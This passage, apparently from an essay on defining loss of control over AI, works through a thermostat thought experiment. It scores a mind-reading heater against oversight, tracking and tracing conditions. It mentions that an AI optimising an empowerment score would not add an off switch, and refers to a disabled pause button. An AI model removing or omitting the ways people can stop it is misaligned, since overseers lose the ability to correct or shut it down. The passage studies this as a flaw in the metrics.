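The table's third row uses Heitzig and Potham's measure and assumes that she could come to want any of the eleven temperatures. The mind-reading heater gets the same score as a perfect dial. An AI system that aimed only to increase this score would have no reason to add an off switch, unless the goals counted in the score included being able to overrule the heater. The disabled pause button was the same kind of result.

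Under definitions based on oversight, both heaters count the same, because nobody can constrain either one. If loss of control also requires unintended consequences, as in the 2025 definition that Chin and colleagues quote, nobody has lost control so far, and nobody can be said to have lost it until something goes wrong.

Whether the heater meets the tracking condition again depends on which reasons count. If the tenant's lungs need 21 °C and she wants 17, the mind-reading heater tracks her wish and not her health. If she goes away in January and stops caring how warm the flat is, it doesn't track the landlord's interest in protecting the pipes. A lodger who moved in with her would have no influence over the room, like Yang and colleagues' bystander. The tracing condition is easier to apply. If the pipes burst, the tenant couldn't have prevented it by changing a setting, so the landlord should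 hold responsible whoever decided to sell a heater that nobody could reset.

He might also ask whether anyone can still change the heater's setting. If the manufacturer can change it remotely, the tenant gets her 22 °C only as long as the manufacturer allows it, much as she did when the kind landlord set the temperature from his phone. If even the manufacturer can't change it, she isn't at anyone's mercy, but nobody can help her when the heater makes a mistake.
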